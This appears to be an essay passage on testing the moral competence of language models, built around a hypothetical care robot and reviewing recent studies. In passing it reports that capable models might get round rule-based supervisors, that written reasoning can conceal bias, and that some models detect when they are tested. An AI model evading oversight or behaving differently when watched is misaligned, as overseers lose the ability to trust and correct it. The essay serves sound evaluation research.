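Testers could easily miss this, because few people change their minds during a visit. If the designers have Lena ask Mrs M. again just before answering, and the model treats asking and answering as a single step, the checker finds no violation. The checker covers every state in the model, whereas a test covers only a sample.

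As with Dennis and colleagues' robot, the proof covers only the model, and the real bedroom may differ from it. Lena may mistake a nod at the television for a yes. The model includes no neighbours, but one may be listening in the corridor. The requirement can also be wrong. If Mrs M. agrees only because her son is standing over her, Lena can meet the requirement and still act wrongly.

A further problem with a language model is that it contains no explicit norm to verify. Designers can add a rule-based program to supervise it, but Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, expects that a capable model could easily get round such a program. Whether it could depends on the rule. A simple program could stop Lena from opening Mrs M.'s file for anyone who is not on her list, but it would be much worse at detecting that "I'd cancel your holiday if I were you" reveals the results.

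### Performance and competence

In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a paper in *Nature* on how to test the moral competence of language models. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the university where one of the team works, the paper's main distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The family-rule Lena performed perfectly during its 200 visits but was not competent, because Mrs M.'s agreement was what made it permissible to tell the relatives.

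Haas and colleagues think the main obstacle to testing for competence is what they call the facsimile problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) describes it as the problem that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to express. For example, a model trained on many discussions of medical confidentiality might write well about consent by imitating them.

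Haas and colleagues want testers to use questions unlike any in the training data and to repeat them in different words and formats. Researchers have found models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they picked from a list or replied briefly in their own words.

Testers also face what the team calls moral multidimensionality, which means that the facts that matter vary with the context. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it may be fine if you are planning a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A good test would change relevant and irrelevant facts separately and check that only the relevant ones affect the answer. With Lena, testers could change whether Mrs M. has agreed, which should matter, and then the colour of the visitor's coat, which should not.

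The last difficulty is that moral norms differ between cultures and between areas of life, and Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can remove it. In some families, relatives expect to hear a diagnosis before the patient does, and testers from such families might mark the consent rule as a mistake. The team suggests a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Those tests could show whether a robot meets local expectations, but someone would still have to ask whether the expectations are fair to the patient.

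### Do models choose as they argue?

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for a gap between the reasons models give and the choices they make. They used six classic dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, in which a man could steal a drug to save his wife's life. They put these to 13 language models, using three styles of prompt, and collected more than 600 answers. Other language models then sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment at Stage 1, through following society's rules at Stage 4, to universal principles at Stage 6.

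The judges put 86% of the answers in Stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20% for humans. Some models, especially mid-sized ones, argued from high principles but made choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of Stages 3 and 4, a mismatch they call moral decoupling. This suggests that models have learned in training to sound like mature moral reasoners but not to reason that way.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Across all the models, reasons and choices were strongly associated (0.61 on a scale where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one). Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, not their choices. Someone can argue at Stage 5 that Heinz should steal the drug or that he should not, so a principled argument for obeying the law need not be incoherent. Kasat and colleagues also criticise the models for reasoning at nearly the same stage about every dilemma,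 but a good nurse might appeal to principles every time and still reach different verdicts because the facts differ.

### Challenging a model's reasons

Henselmans and colleagues tested whether models could defend their reasons. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas that have no clearly preferable answer. A judge model identified the type of argument in each response and posed the critical questions for that type. For example, if the argument was that Lena should tell the son his mother's results because he would otherwise worry, the questions might be how likely he is to worry and what else telling him would lead to. Two judge models then scored the replies on whether they were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

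Most models did well. The judges found a failure in 18.2% of 6,778 scored defences, and two models accounted for about two-thirds of those failures. GPT-5.4 failed in 1.0% of its defences, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8%, mostly because it hedged. Outright self-contradiction was rare. But, as Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge, a model lost marks for qualifying its view after a good question, which is often what we would want a nurse to do.

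They conclude that the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis is false for these dilemmas. According to that hypothesis, a process that only copies surface patterns will collapse when someone challenges the steps of its argument. The models didn't collapse, but this may be either because they were doing more than copying or because copying is good enough to survive this kind of questioning. The second explanation is plausible for systems that, as Henselmans and colleagues note, can out-persuade prepared human debaters. The family-rule Lena could also defend medical confidentiality well.

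The team also compared the reasoning that models wrote before a verdict with the justification they gave afterwards. Every model it could compare switched to a different type of argument on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. A hospital that reads only the justification may therefore misunderstand how the model reached its verdict.

### Are the tests too harsh?

For *MoReBench* (2025), philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis of each dilemma should contain. Strong models' analyses met only about 60% to 75% of the criteria, weighted by importance. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written checklists and the models had written essays. When three leading models wrote checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, they covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' content.

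Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After language models rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

This is good evidence that models can identify many of the considerations that matter. But a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, covered 86.2% of the philosophers' content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6%. Either small models are about as good at this as much larger ones, or the task is too easy to separate them. Including consent in a checklist also doesn't show that a model will base its actions on consent. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't show whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

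A robot also has to notice which facts matter without anyone pointing them out. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that most tests use ready-made scenarios in which the moral features are already highlighted. Lazar describes their own test, which used 12 cases, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* Judges who did not know who had written each analysis rated the models at least as highly as people, but the models did worse when the team added irrelevant detail. In a later test with 1,000 cases, Lazar's group found that such detail no longer stopped models from picking out the relevant facts. Those cases were still written stories, though, and Lazar thinks that whoever condenses a real situation into a few hundred words has already picked out most of what matters.

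### When models have to act

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested what nine models do, rather than what they say, in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak, but has instructions to wait for legal review. The team wrote every scenario at five levels of seriousness, and each level in five wordings that did not differ in any morally relevant fact. They ran each combination 100 times.

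At one level of seriousness, rewording alone caused a 99-percentage-point change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action. For eight of the nine models, the largest such change exceeded 50 points.

Libert and colleagues also scored each model from 0 to 1 on each job. A model scores well if its choices don't depend on the wording, shift steadily in one direction or not at all as the stakes rise, and aren't random. It must also pick the option that everyone involved prefers, when there is one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on answering a customer's questions about data policy, so a hospital could not have predicted the second result from the first.

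A model can score high without acting rightly. On the data-policy job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the details and Kimi K2.6 usually withheld them, yet they scored 0.81 and 0.80. A low score is more informative, because a hospital can't rely on a robot whose decision depends on how someone words a request. Three scripted scenarios are a small sample, and newer models have replaced some of those tested, but a hospital would have to run similar tests on any replacement.

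Tests would also have to use the exact settings planned for the robot. In Libert and colleagues' simulation of insider trading, the model DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs when the randomness of its output was at the lowest setting, and in 53.3% at a middle setting.

Some recent models also show signs of detecting when they are being tested, which Lazar mentions as an obstacle to studying how they respond to orders from illegitimate regimes.

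### Would wider testing be enough?

A behaviourist can accept all these results and conclude only that hospitals should test more widely. The family-rule Lena's behaviour revealed its rule when it told the son. To catch this earlier, the hospital would have had to test it with relatives Mrs M. did not want informed and friends she did. The studies that reworded scenarios and challenged arguments also measured behaviour, since a model's replies are part of what it does.

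Brophy takes this position on machines that use language models, defining moral competence by how reliably a system behaves rather than how it deliberates. Brophy's ten criteria for competence include sensitivity to context and openness to correction. On this account, the two versions of Lena differ in competence because they would treat the son differently.

This is a good reply to the claim that the distinction between performance and competence refutes behaviourism, but it is less helpful for deciding when to stop testing. Two yes-or-no facts, such as whether a visitor is a relative and whether Mrs M. has agreed, give only four combinations. Twenty such facts give about a million, which a simulator running one case a second could test in about 12 days. With 40 facts, it would need about 35,000 years.

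The hospital could test a random sample instead. If Lena made a mistake in one in 1,000 cases, its chance of passing 3,000 random cases would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Passing them all would therefore be good evidence that Lena makes mistakes less often than that, but only in the kinds of situation the hospital sampled. If nobody thought to include family quarrels, the result would not show how well Lena handles them.

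To trust Lena in unfamiliar situations, the hospital needs some reason to think that it will keep behaving as it has. Lazar looks for that reason in coherence, which means that a model's judgements make sense together. Lazar's group offered models pairs of options, improved one option in small steps, and checked whether the models chose it more often after each improvement. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while a model not yet trained in how to behave scored 10%. Lazar suspects that models are less coherent on subjects far from that training, which would weaken the case for trusting them in unfamiliar situations, but the group has not yet tested this.

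### Looking inside

The hospital could also examine how Lena works. A behaviourist has no reason to object, because behaviour can be what makes a robot acceptable even if watching it is not the only way to predict it. Engineers inspect the steel in a bridge to predict how the bridge will behave under a heavier lorry, and an inspector can read Lena's program to predict how Lena will behave.

We can learn much less by inspecting a language model than by inspecting explicit rules. Henselmans and colleagues report that researchers can trace some causes inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on the morally important facts. A model's written reasoning is an unreliable substitute, because it can justify a biased verdict without mentioning the bias. Some companies also encrypt this reasoning or release only a summary.

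Suppose researchers found a part of Lena's model that becomes active when Mrs M. agrees to share her results, and Lena stopped sharing them when the researchers disabled that part. They would have good evidence that her agreement affects the decision. They would still need to test whether the same part works when she agrees through an interpreter. But even a partial finding can show the hospital what to test. If the researchers found that the word "son" also made the model more likely to share the results, the hospital would know to test a case with a son whom Mrs M. no longer trusts.
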